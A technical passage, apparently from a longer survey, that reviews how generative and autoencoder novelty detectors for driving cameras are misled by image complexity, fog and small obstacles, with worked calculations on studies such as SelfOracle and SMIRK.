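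Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent distribution and each $\alpha$ depends on the network's weights for one colour channel. The three numbers are the amounts by which the pixel variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN. They are all positive and the squares can't be negative, so SVHN's house numbers get a higher density whatever weights the network learns. Roughly, the density peaks near the average image, and images that vary less stay closer to the peak.

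This predicts that lowering an image's contrast will raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose. Fog lowers the contrast of a camera frame in a very similar way.

### Subtracting the size of the compressed file

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models*, used images of random noise to isolate the effect of complexity. They averaged the noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, until the whole image was a single flat colour. As the images became simpler, their likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose.

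The study measured each image's complexity by compressing it with a lossless format such as PNG and taking the file size in bits per dimension. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between file size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing. File size alone detected unfamiliar images about as well or as poorly as the likelihood did. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, PNG size had an AUROC of 0.077 and Glow's likelihood had one of 0.083.

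Their correction subtracts one from the other:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

Both terms are in bits per dimension, with $L(x)$ the compressed size, and a higher $S$ means a more unfamiliar image. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.4 bits under the model and 5.4 as a compressed file, while a simple unfamiliar image takes 2.4 and 3.4 respectively. The model's bits alone would flag the familiar photograph. The corrected scores are −2.0 for the familiar photograph and −1.0 for the unfamiliar image, so the unfamiliar image correctly scores higher. The compressor works as a general-purpose model of images, so $S$ measures how much the specialist model gains from its training data.

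With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a compressor called FLIF, the AUROCs were:

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Single flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| German traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| Other photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 |

The gains are largest for the simplest images and much smaller for photographs of similar complexity to the training set. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. The choice of compressor can also make a large difference. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

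Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, had far less success with this correction. With JPEG2000 as the compressor and CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, they reproduced the good result on house numbers (AUROC 0.941) but got 0.528 on CelebA and 0.360 on TinyImageNet, a set of varied photographs. Serrà and colleagues had reported 0.875 on TinyImageNet with the same compressor and Glow. With house numbers as the familiar set, the correction reversed the original problem, so that complex images scored as familiar, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 0.081.

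### The same bias in other models

Osada and colleagues also give a mechanism for flows. In a latent space of 3,072 dimensions with a standard Gaussian prior, nearly all familiar codes lie in a shell about 55 units from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. Simple images get pulled inwards. Images of house numbers should land well outside the shell, but this pull brings them back to almost exactly 55 units. A detector that measures distance from the shell therefore also misses them, with an AUROC of 0.479. This is evidence against scoring the code instead of the picture, at least in flows.

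Osada and colleagues instead measure each image's complexity, using its compressed size, as well as its latent density. They fit a distribution to these pairs of numbers from familiar images and flag any input whose pair is rare. With a flow called ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was above 0.91 on every unfamiliar set they tried, including house numbers and faces. When house numbers were the familiar data, the same design's AUROC fell below 0.6 on one set. All these tests check whether an image comes from another dataset, and they say they did not study the harder task of finding an unfamiliar object.

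Diffusion models, which learn to remove added noise from images, show this bias mainly when the added noise is faint. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, point out that faint noise is easier to identify on a plain image than on a detailed one, whether or not the image is familiar. To correct for this, they subtract the average loss over all noise levels from the loss at low noise levels. For a model trained on clothing and tested on digits, this raised the AUROC from 0.784 to 1.000.

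With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, the uncorrected loss already scored 0.941, and the correction added at most 0.023. The 0.941 is hard to reconcile with the paper's plot. There, the CIFAR-10 images have the higher average loss across the noise levels, so a score that treats high loss as novel should fall below 0.5.

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) found that many of the corrections designed for other generative models fail when applied to VAEs. It instead measures how much the likelihood of an image improves when the encoder is retrained on that image alone, which requires a lot of computation for every camera frame. *An Efficient Approach to Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Zeng and Liu, 2023) combines a complexity estimate with a different task for the VAE, restoring an image from a degraded copy.

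*Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2022) shows that even the direction of the bias depends on what the decoder assumes about pixels. One common choice, the continuous Bernoulli distribution, gives high-contrast images higher likelihoods. Another, which assigns a probability to each of the 256 brightness levels, gives low-contrast images higher likelihoods because the VAE reconstructs them better. With squared error, a perfect reconstruction scores the same at any brightness, so the remaining bias comes from the second effect, the difficulty of reconstructing contrast.

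### How fog shrinks the error

A simple model of fog mixes the clear frame $J$ with a flat grey of brightness $A$:

$$I=tJ+(1-t)A$$

The number $t$ is the share of the scene's light that gets through, so $t=1$ is clear air and $t=0$ is solid grey. Write $R$ for the whole process of encoding and decoding. Because the fog formula is a mixture, the error is easy to work out if $R$ rebuilds a mixture of two frames as the same mixture of their reconstructions:

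$$I-R(I)=t\left(J-R(J)\right)+(1-t)\left(A-R(A)\right)$$

If the network also reproduces a flat grey frame exactly, the last term vanishes. Each pixel's error shrinks by $t$, and the mean squared error by $t^2$:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(I)=t^2\,\mathrm{MSE}(J)$$

Fog with $t=0.5$ reduces the error to a quarter of its original value. The two-pixel camera, whose autoencoder returns the average brightness for both pixels, meets both conditions. Its frame with brightnesses 0.8 and 0.2 had an error of 0.09. Fog of brightness 0.7 at $t=0.5$ changes the brightnesses to 0.75 and 0.45, and the error drops to 0.0225.

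Besides missing the fog itself, the detector can miss obstacles in it. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.002 and an obstacle on a clear day produces an error of 0.006. At $t=0.5$ the same obstacle produces an error of only 0.0015, which is too low to trigger the alarm. A detector of this kind would become less sensitive to obstacles as fog made them harder for a human or automated driver to see.

Plain surfaces have a similar effect. If the blank side of a lorry fills half the frame and the network can reproduce a flat patch, that half adds almost nothing to the average error. The error for a street scene might drop from 0.0012 to 0.0006 as the lorry blocks the view.

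### When the fog calculation fails

The four-pixel camera does not meet the second condition. Its decoder can only produce a sky twice as bright as the road, so it can't reproduce flat grey. With fog of brightness 0.8 and $t=0.5$, the ordinary frame's sky pixels become 0.81 and 0.79, and its road pixels become 0.61 and 0.59. The code is 0.44, so the decoder returns 0.88 for the sky and 0.44 for the road. The error is 0.0161, which is 40 times the clear-day error and eight times the threshold.

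The same fog therefore triggers the alarm in only one of the two toy cameras. A convolutional network with a long code can probably reproduce flat patches anywhere in the frame, because it has learned many of them from sky and asphalt. A network with a very short code may reconstruct a dark road under a bright sky whatever the input. Real networks are also nonlinear, so even where the error shrinks, there is no reason to expect it to follow $t^2$ exactly.

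Real fog also blocks more light from objects farther away. If half the light gets through from 50 metres, 87% gets through from 10 metres and only 25% from 100. Assuming each part of the image behaves separately, squaring these shares gives the fraction of the error that remains, which is about three quarters for the road 10 metres away and about 6% for an object 100 metres away.

In darkness, $A=0$, and the formula again predicts a smaller error. But cameras amplify both signal and noise at night, and an autoencoder with a short code can't reproduce random noise. If the daytime error is 0.0012 and $t=0.5$, the scene contributes 0.0003 at night and noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 adds 0.0009, so the total is again 0.0012. Headlights and street lamps also add contrast. Darkness doesn't always score as familiar, since Amini and colleagues' detector flagged nearly all night frames.

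Rain could raise or lower reconstruction error, because spray and low cloud remove detail from the scene while streaks and drops on the lens add it. Yamaç and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder was slightly worse than chance at detecting rain. It also rebuilt blurred photographs no better than sharp ones, even though blurred ones are simpler, so complexity bias doesn't show up in every network.

### Cheap corrections and what they can do about fog

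Chauhan and colleagues deal with contrast by stretching it before the image enters the VAE. They map the 5th percentile of brightness to 0 and the 95th to 1, and clip values outside that range. Together with a brightness correction, this raised the AUROCs of a VAE trained on CelebA from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88 on the other photographic datasets.

Under the simple fog formula, however, stretching removes the fog completely. Fog shifts the percentiles in the same way as the pixels, so the stretched foggy frame is identical to the stretched clear one, apart from rounding and camera noise. The benefit is that the obstacle's error returns to its clear-day size, but the fog itself also gets a clear-day score and triggers no alarm. Pomerleau's correlation score has the same property where the two conditions hold. An engineer who wants an alarm for fog itself needs another measurement.

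One option is to flag unusually small errors as well as unusually large ones. Serrà and colleagues tested this idea on likelihoods, scoring each image by how far its likelihood was from the average in either direction. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.845 on house numbers and from 0.024 to 0.963 on flat colours, but fell from 0.621 to 0.458 on CelebA. In driving, fog lowers the error and an obstacle raises it, so a foggy frame with an obstacle may still fall in the normal range.

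### Image entropy on driving data

Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, brought the complexity correction to driving. They used image entropy as the measure of complexity, and examined how it behaves in fog and rain. The usual definition counts how often each brightness level occurs:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

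where $p_i$ is the share of pixels at level $i$. A flat frame has an entropy of 0 bits, and a frame that uses all 256 levels equally has 8. Entropy is quick to compute, but it ignores where the pixels are. A frame split into a black half and a white half has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a fine checkerboard, which is much harder for most autoencoders to rebuild. Compressed size would usually reflect the arrangement as well.

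The fog formula gives a rough estimate of the change. At $t=0.5$, the range of the frame's brightness values halves, so pairs of neighbouring levels merge and the entropy falls by about 1 bit. Under the earlier assumptions, the reconstruction error falls to a quarter of its former value.

Feng and colleagues adjust the VAE's novelty score by comparing each frame's entropy with a baseline, for which they give values of 4.657 and 5.364. They write that the adjustment acts on frames whose entropy is below the baseline, which makes sense if the aim is to stop plain frames from passing as familiar. But this conflicts with Equation 7 in the preprint, which takes a minimum and, as printed, changes only the scores of frames above the baseline.

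Suppose the baseline $H_0$ is 5.364, a foggy frame has an entropy of 4.364 and a detailed frame has an entropy of 6.0. The factor $\max(1,H_0/H)$ multiplies the foggy frame's score by 1.23 and leaves the detailed frame's score unchanged, while $\min(1,H_0/H)$ leaves the foggy frame's score unchanged and multiplies the detailed frame's by 0.89. Both raise the foggy frame relative to the detailed one, so a misprint that swaps them needn't reverse a ranking. It would matter to anyone who copied the version with the minimum and kept an old threshold, because the foggy frame's own score wouldn't change. Even the version with the maximum would make up for only a little of a fourfold drop in error.

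Feng and colleagues ran tests on fog, darkness and rain using Synthia, a dataset of computer-generated street scenes, and nuScenes, a collection of real recordings from Boston and Singapore. They measured precision and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. The entropy correction did not improve fog detection on Synthia.

This exception is awkward because the argument from complexity is clearest for fog. There are a few possible explanations. A correction of this kind does nothing for foggy frames that stay above the baseline, and it may be too weak for those that fall far below it. It can also add false alarms by raising the scores of familiar frames that happen to be plain, such as an empty road under an overcast sky. Comparing foggy and clear frames of equal entropy would help to distinguish between these explanations.

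## How much a small hazard moves a whole-frame score

Fog and darkness change the whole image, but a box on the road changes only a small part of it. The box may therefore barely raise the frame's average error, even when the autoencoder reconstructs it very badly.

### The dilution formula

Suppose a hazard fills a fraction $f$ of the frame, and the average error of its pixels is $r$ times that of the background pixels. If the background has a mean squared error of $b$, the whole-frame score is

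$$(1-f)\,b+f\,r\,b=b\left(1+f(r-1)\right)$$

A hazard that fills 1% of the frame, with errors ten times the background's, therefore raises the score by 9%.

Whether a 9% rise triggers an alarm depends on how much the score varies between ordinary frames. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor for predicting crashes of simulated cars, and gives an example in which a Gamma distribution with shape 15 and rate 392 is fitted to a VAE's errors on ordinary driving images. The mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038, and the standard deviation is 26% of the mean. A threshold that 1% of ordinary frames exceed is 1.70 times the mean, a ratio that depends only on the shape. A frame with average background error therefore triggers the alarm only if $f(r-1)$ is at least 0.70.

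The same fit gives the requirements for other false alarm rates:

| False alarms on ordinary frames | Threshold divided by mean error | Share of frame needed if $r=10$ | $r$ needed at 0.1% of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.46 | 5.1% | 460 |
| 1% | 1.70 | 7.7% | 700 |
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 11% | 990 |

An $r$ of 700 is probably impossible. The mean error of 0.038 suggests that pixel values run from 0 to 1. If so, no squared error can exceed 1, and $r$ can't exceed about 26. In that case, a hazard that fills less than about 2.8% of an average frame can't trigger the 1% alarm, whatever it looks like.

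A smaller hazard can still push a frame over the threshold if the frame's score was already close to it, but this rarely happens. With $f$ at 0.1% and $r$ at 10, the score rises by 0.9%, and the share of frames that trigger the alarm rises from 1% to about 1.1%. The AUROC for separating frames with such a hazard from frames without one is about 0.51.

The formula assumes that the hazard doesn't affect the reconstruction of the background. In the four-pixel camera, the white box did affect it, by changing the code and brightening the whole output. A single object can noticeably raise a whole-frame score only if it is large, is reconstructed very badly, or disrupts the reconstruction of the rest of the image. A traffic sign raised the score noticeably in an experiment in the CARLA driving simulator.

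### The size of real obstacles

*Lost and Found* (2016) is a dataset of 112 stereo video sequences of streets and car parks, with 37 types of obstacle, including lost cargo. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, report that obstacles make up 0.12% of the pixels in its test images and that the average obstacle fills 0.08% of the image. With SelfOracle's fit, an obstacle of that size would need an $r$ of about 870.

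Some evaluations leave out the smallest obstacles. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) notes that very small obstacles are common in all its datasets, and removes those under 225 pixels, about 0.01% of a frame, from Lost and Found.

The choice of dataset can change the conclusion. In RoadAnomaly21, a set of web images that Chan and colleagues assembled, the average unfamiliar object fills 4.1% of the image. At that size, an $r$ of about 18 would be enough, so a whole-frame score might work reasonably well for animals and strange vehicles seen at close range.

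Distance makes the problem worse because an object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance. The Lost and Found camera has a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so a box 50 cm wide and 50 cm high is about 11.5 pixels across at 100 metres and fills 0.006% of the frame. If $r$ is 10, the box would fill the required 7.7% only when less than three metres away.

That is far too late to brake. Munawar and Creusot's *Structural Inpainting of Road Patches for Anomaly Detection* takes 0.8 g as the upper limit for safe deceleration. At that rate, a car travelling at 120 km/h needs about 71 metres to stop, plus 33 metres for every second of delay.

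### Scoring the worst part of the frame

One alternative is to divide the frame into patches, average the errors within each patch and use the highest average as the score. With 100 equal patches, an obstacle that fills 0.1% of the frame fills 10% of a patch if it lies entirely within that patch.

But every patch adds another chance of a false alarm. If each had a 1% false alarm rate and the patches were independent, 63% of ordinary frames would trigger an alarm. Keeping the whole-frame rate at 1% requires about 0.01% per patch. If patch errors followed the same Gamma shape as whole-frame errors, the threshold would rise to 2.25 times the mean, and the obstacle would need an $r$ of about 13.5, which is still far below 700.

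The real improvement is probably smaller because patch errors vary more than whole-frame errors, since foliage is harder to reconstruct than sky. With a Gamma shape of 2 instead of 15, the threshold would be 5.9 times the mean and the required $r$ about 50. Engineers could set a separate threshold for each position in the frame, but trees and parked cars change position in the frame as the vehicle moves.

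Averaging only the worst pixels avoids the patch boundaries but has a similar weakness, because an obstacle has to stand out against the ordinary details that are hardest to reconstruct instead of the average background. In Amini and colleagues' VAE, those details included adjacent vehicles and the distant horizon. Suppose the worst 1% of pixels in an ordinary frame, mostly along sharp edges, all have errors 8 times the background's. An obstacle with an $r$ of 10 that fills 0.1% of the frame replaces a tenth of those pixels and raises the score from 8 to only 8.2. With an $r$ of 50, the score would reach 12.2.

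### Reconstructing patches of road

Another way to avoid dilution is to train the model on small patches from the start. In *Real-time small obstacle detection on highways using compressive RBM road reconstruction* (2015), Creusot and Munawar trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early neural network that encodes and regenerates its input, to reconstruct road appearance. They compared observed patches with their reconstructions, and tested the method on synthetic textures and on video of real objects on highways. They report that it detected anomalies better than classic image processing.

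Lis and colleagues' later version of this detector used patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The average Lost and Found obstacle has an area of about 26 such patches, so dilution is no longer a problem. But a full Lost and Found frame contains 32,768 patches, so a 1% false alarm rate per patch would mean about 330 false detections per frame.

*Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic Segmentation* (Ohgushi, Horiguchi and Yamanaka, 2020) points out that detectors trained only on road also flag ordinary vehicles, traffic signs and buildings. In the paper's comparison on Lost and Found, the Boltzmann machine had a pixel-level AUROC of 0.86 on the road area and 0.74 on the whole image excluding the camera car.

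Munawar and Creusot tried to reduce false alarms on the road itself. Their network predicts a 15-by-15-pixel patch from the 50-by-50-pixel region around it, so it can learn that a lane marking usually continues. They trained it on 100,000 samples from 2,000 images of empty roads. In their examples, it reconstructed lane markings well but not the rarer text painted on the road, so this harmless text stood out as an anomaly.

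The network can take the pattern for its prediction from the current frame or from a similar patch in an earlier one. Using the current frame is risky because an obstacle that covers much of the patch can influence its own reconstruction. Using an earlier frame avoids this, but *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* argues that it would cause false alarms when the car enters a road with a new texture. Munawar and Creusot show their system detecting a dummy obstacle they added to a video, but they give no detection or false alarm rates. They also acknowledge that the system will miss an obstacle that looks like a common road feature.

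### Scoring only the road

Averaging over only the road dilutes an obstacle's error less, without creating thousands of separate tests. In the Lost and Found test images, obstacles cover about 0.12% of the whole frame but about 0.8% of the labelled road, because the road fills only about 15% of the frame. If the threshold stayed at 1.70 times the mean, the required $r$ would fall from about 580 to about 90.

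Scoring only the road area requires another model to find the road, and that model's mistakes affect the score. If it leaves an obstacle out of the road area, the obstacle no longer counts. The road surface also produces errors. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* replaces patches of road with a plausible continuation of their surroundings, and warns that plain pixel differences would give many false positives because of markings and texture. It therefore trains another network to identify which differences matter.

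Ohgushi and colleagues at Toyota use the road as a weight instead of a strict boundary. Their encoder network assigns each pixel a probability for each of 20 labels, such as road or car. A decoder then rebuilds the photograph from the last features the encoder computes before those probabilities. These features keep more detail than the finished label map. The system runs the original and rebuilt images through VGG19, a standard image-recognition network, and adds up the differences at five of its layers to get a perceptual difference $L$ for each pixel.

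It multiplies $L$ by the entropy of the label probabilities, which is high where the encoder is unsure what it sees. The product is the anomaly map. The system then groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions called superpixels, and gives region $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i=\alpha_i\sum_j n_j\,p_j\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the average anomaly of region $i$, $n_j$ the number of pixels in region $j$, $p_j$ that region's average probability of being road, and $d_{ij}$ the distance between the centres of the two regions. The constant $w$ is the median distance between regions. A region scores highly if it is anomalous and has a lot of road near it, so an obstacle can keep a high score even if the encoder doesn't label it as road.

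On Lost and Found, this last step left the AUROC within the road area unchanged at 0.95 but raised the AUROC over the whole image from 0.81 to 0.96. The gain therefore came mainly from suppressing errors away from the road.

The reconstruction contributed little. The whole-image AUROC was still 0.94 without the perceptual difference, and it was 0.92 without the entropy. The labelling network and the road weighting alone could therefore provide most of the performance. *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024) drops reconstruction and uses only a labelling network, which makes detection faster.

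Ohgushi and colleagues also tested the method on 200 highway images with real and synthetic obstacles. Its F1 score over all pixels was 0.452, compared with 0.197 for a labelling network trained on 300 images with obstacles. This is a large improvement but still a modest score, which shows that a method can have a high AUROC on one dataset and perform much less well on another measure and dataset. The road weighting also hid a warning sign on an emergency vehicle parked at the roadside, and the researchers acknowledge that the method has difficulty with obstacles away from the road.

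### SMIRK and detector crops

A detector crop is the part of the image inside the box an object detector draws around something it finds. Scoring only the crop removes most of the background from the average. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, did this in SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for a simulated car. They published it with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated conditions. Those conditions are limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

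SMIRK's radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. The YOLOv5 object detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the input resembles the training data, and a high reconstruction error cancels the braking. This is meant to keep the car from braking for a cone or a sphere that the detector has mistaken for a person. A false novelty alarm is dangerous because it may stop SMIRK from braking for a real pedestrian. Richter and Roy's car, by contrast, slowed down when it detected something unfamiliar.

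Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the entire image. This showed promise for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the errors for images with and without the unfamiliar shapes were too similar to tell apart. They attribute this to the background outweighing the anomaly, as the dilution formula predicts. They then tried three kinds of crop: a square around the centre of the detector's box, the whole box padded with grey, and the box's contents stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian, which worked best.

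The final autoencoder compresses the crop to 1,024 numbers and rejects it if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. The team set this threshold to reject roughly as many validation images as there were known outliers, which required examples of unfamiliar objects. The table gives the results within 80 metres on the developers' test images and on a separate verification set.

| | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
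|---|---|---|
| Developers' test: false detections | 444 | 13 |
| Developers' test: missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |
| Verification: false detections | 330 | 23 |
| Verification: missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The autoencoder rejected every basic shape that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. The remaining false detections were badly placed boxes around real pedestrians. Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit of one false detection per thousand images.

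On the verification set, the autoencoder also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres. This raised the miss rate at that range from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the project's limit of 7%. Of those rejections, 2,546 (92%) were of the set's only adult man, a construction worker, and the training set had no construction workers. The autoencoder correctly flagged him as unfamiliar, but the vehicle still needed to brake.

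In simulated drives, the complete system braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which featured the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the basic shapes in the other 13 scenarios. It also did well when the team varied the scenarios' numerical settings by up to 10%.

Even with cropping, the autoencoder couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians within 10 metres, so SMIRK switches the check off at that range. The team attributes the failure to a shortage of close-up training images. The autoencoder also scores only what YOLOv5 has already identified as a pedestrian. This suits a system meant to prevent false braking, but lost cargo that YOLOv5 doesn't flag would get no novelty score.

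## Predicting crashes of simulated cars from reconstruction error

Testing whether reconstruction error rises before a crash takes hundreds of crashes, and recordings of real driving contain almost none. Stocco and colleagues therefore tested the monitor SelfOracle in a driving simulator (preprint 2019, published at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in 2020). SelfOracle has to predict misbehaviours (collisions and departures from the road) early enough for the car to respond.

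### Seventy-two simulated drives

The experiments used the Udacity simulator, in which one car drives around a closed track with no other traffic. One of three neural networks steered the car: Epoch, Chauffeur, or Nvidia's DAVE-2. The networks had learned by imitating a human who drove ten laps of each track in sunny weather at up to 30 miles per hour, which produced 124,638 training images.

Each network drove each of three tracks (Lake, Jungle and Mountain) under eight conditions, for a total of 72 runs of two laps each. The conditions were the sunny weather of the training data, a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-and-night cycle combined with each of rain, snow and fog. The weather strengthened and weakened on a 60-second cycle, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 particles per second. After a misbehaviour, the simulator moved the car to the next section of track and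 continued the run.

Stocco and colleagues tried five models for reconstructing camera frames. Four are autoencoders that work on one frame at a time: a simple one with a single hidden layer, a deep one with five fully connected layers, a convolutional one and a VAE. The fifth is an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs and predicts the current frame from previous ones. None of the five needs information from inside the steering network, so an engineer could attach the same monitor to a different steering network.

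For comparison, they rebuilt the input check from DeepRoad, an earlier testing tool whose code was not public. The check extracts features from each image with the VGG19 recognition network, reduces them to three numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest training images. It takes about 45 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3 for the autoencoders, so they limited it to 3,000 training images.

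### The Gamma threshold

SelfOracle sets its alarm threshold by fitting a curve to the reconstruction errors $e$ from nominal driving. The curve is a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and can have a long upper tail:

$$f(e)=\frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,e^{\alpha-1}\exp(-\beta e)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the shape, $\beta$ is the rate and $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A short numerical search finds the best-fitting $\alpha$, and dividing it by the mean error gives $\beta$. The engineer then chooses an acceptable false alarm rate and sets the threshold at the error that would be exceeded with that probability under the fitted distribution. In the VAE fit from the earlier dilution calculation, the threshold is 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%.

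Fitting a curve helps because large errors are rare in nominal driving. If the alarm threshold is above every recorded error, the false alarm rate estimated from the raw data is zero, which is too low.

Stocco and colleagues justify the Gamma shape by assuming that each pixel's error follows a normal distribution centred on zero. If the pixels were also independent and equally variable, the average of $K$ squared errors would have a Gamma distribution with shape $K/2$. The steering networks used colour images of 66 by 200 pixels, which have 39,600 values, so the shape would be 19,800 and the error would vary by less than 1% from frame to frame. A shape of 15 corresponds to 30 independent values. Pixel errors evidently rise and fall together, since some stretches of road are harder to reconstruct than others. The Gamma curve describes the errors reasonably well, but the argument about pixels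 doesn't guarantee that its far tail is right.

SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames before comparing it with the threshold. If one frame has an error of 0.10 and nine others have errors of 0.04, the average is 0.046, which is below the 5% threshold. The results changed little when the number of frames averaged varied from 4 to 15.

### Which alarms count as correct

An alarm at the moment of impact comes too late to help, so Stocco and colleagues counted only earlier alarms as successes. They ran the monitor on recordings of the drives, which they divided into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds.

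| Frames | Label | Effect of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 890–919 | Normal window | False alarm |
| 920–949 | Anomalous window | Correct prediction |
| 950–999 | Reaction period | Ignored, because it comes too late |
| 1,001–1,060 | Healing period | Ignored while the car recovers |

The reaction period of 50 frames gives the car at least four seconds to respond. An alarm at frame 900 counts as false under these labels, even though the car is already in the weather that will make it leave the road about eight seconds later.

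### Results for the five models

The next table combines the results for the three steering networks. "Caught" is the share of anomalous windows with an alarm, and "nominal alarms" is the share of sunny-driving windows with an alarm.

| Model | AUROC | Caught, 5% threshold | Nominal alarms | Caught, 1% threshold | Nominal alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.924 | 77% | 4.6% | 56% | 0.2% |
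| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72% | 5.2% | 60% | 0.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 4.5% | 11% | 0.9% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 10% | 0 | 4% | 0 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 2.2% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% | 5.4% | 21% | 4.0% |

At the 5% threshold, the VAE detected 405 of 526 misbehaviours and raised 1,027 false alarms in the altered conditions, so about 28% of its alarms were correct. At the 1% threshold, it detected 294 and raised 619 false alarms. The simple autoencoder did slightly better than the VAE at this threshold, which suggests that the VAE's added complexity helped little.

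The count of 1,027 probably understates how often the VAE was in alarm. Stocco and colleagues assume that the first alarm starts a recovery procedure, so they leave out any false-alarm windows that directly follow it. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at the 1% threshold, and its results cover 16,242 normal windows. The VAE's results at the 5% threshold cover only 8,649. If all the missing windows were repeated false alarms, the VAE's score was above the threshold in about 53% of normal windows, compared with the reported false positive rate of 11.9%.

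That reading conflicts with the reported AUROC of 0.924, though, because a detector that flags 77% of anomalous windows and 53% of normal ones can't have an AUROC above about 0.88. Either the AUROC leaves out the same windows or some of them are missing for another reason.

### How an AUROC of 0.92 can go with a catch rate of 10%

The LSTM and the convolutional autoencoder have respectable AUROCs but catch too few misbehaviours to be useful. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on where the threshold is set. Suppose normal windows score between 0.010 and 0.020, windows before a crash score between 0.022 and 0.030, and the Gamma fit puts the threshold at 0.035. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the monitor never raises an alarm because every score is below the threshold.

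The LSTM's threshold was clearly too high, because it should have flagged about 5% of nominal frames but flagged none of the nominal windows. The LSTM's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.329, slightly above the VAE's 0.320, so with a lower threshold it might have matched the VAE. Comparing the models at a fixed threshold therefore partly tests how well the Gamma curve fits each model's errors.

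The convolutional autoencoder unexpectedly raised alarms less often in bad weather. It flagged 2.2% of windows in sunny weather but only 0.5% of normal windows in the altered conditions, possibly because of complexity bias in fog and darkness.

An engineer could adjust such a threshold by looking at the scores before actual crashes, but the method is meant to work without crash data. The engineer can't tell from the nominal data alone that the dangerous windows score just below the threshold.

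### The false alarm rate behind the 77%

In the results table of the preprint by Stocco and colleagues, SelfOracle's VAE anticipated 77% of misbehaviours at the 5% threshold, where it also flagged 4.6% of nominal windows. The introduction reports the same 77% but gives the corresponding false alarm rate in nominal driving as 1%, which contradicts the table. With three-second windows, the 4.6% rate means one false alarm about every 65 seconds on a sunny track that the monitor had seen in training, and a driver would probably switch it off.

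The ICSE version drops the 1% figure from the introduction but keeps the 77%. The table is the same in both versions. The other threshold is the better one to quote for a low false alarm rate. At that threshold, the VAE caught 56% of misbehaviours and flagged 0.2% of nominal windows, or about one false alarm every 25 minutes.

Stocco and colleagues treat the closeness of the 4.6% alarm rate to the intended 5% as support for the Gamma fit. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the threshold was set for single frames and the 4.6% was measured over windows. Averaging over several frames makes an alarm less likely, but each window has 30 frames that could raise one, which makes it more likely. These effects happened to cancel at the 5% threshold but not at the 1% threshold, where the VAE's alarm rate was a fifth of the intended rate.

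### Six seconds of warning

SelfOracle's performance fell only slightly when Stocco and colleagues lengthened the reaction period to 60 frames, so they claim it can predict misbehaviours up to six seconds ahead. The result surprised them, and they advise caution. By design, the weather in their runs worsens smoothly and the altered tracks are always fairly novel, so the frames six seconds before a crash look much like the frames just before it.

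In six seconds of the 60-second weather cycle, the rain changes by about a tenth of its range if it takes the whole cycle to go from one extreme to the other, or a fifth if it also returns in that time. A monitor that responded only to heavy rain would therefore give several seconds of warning before most crashes in heavy rain. It would give no such warning of a child running into the road or a lorry braking ahead, neither of which the simulator contained.

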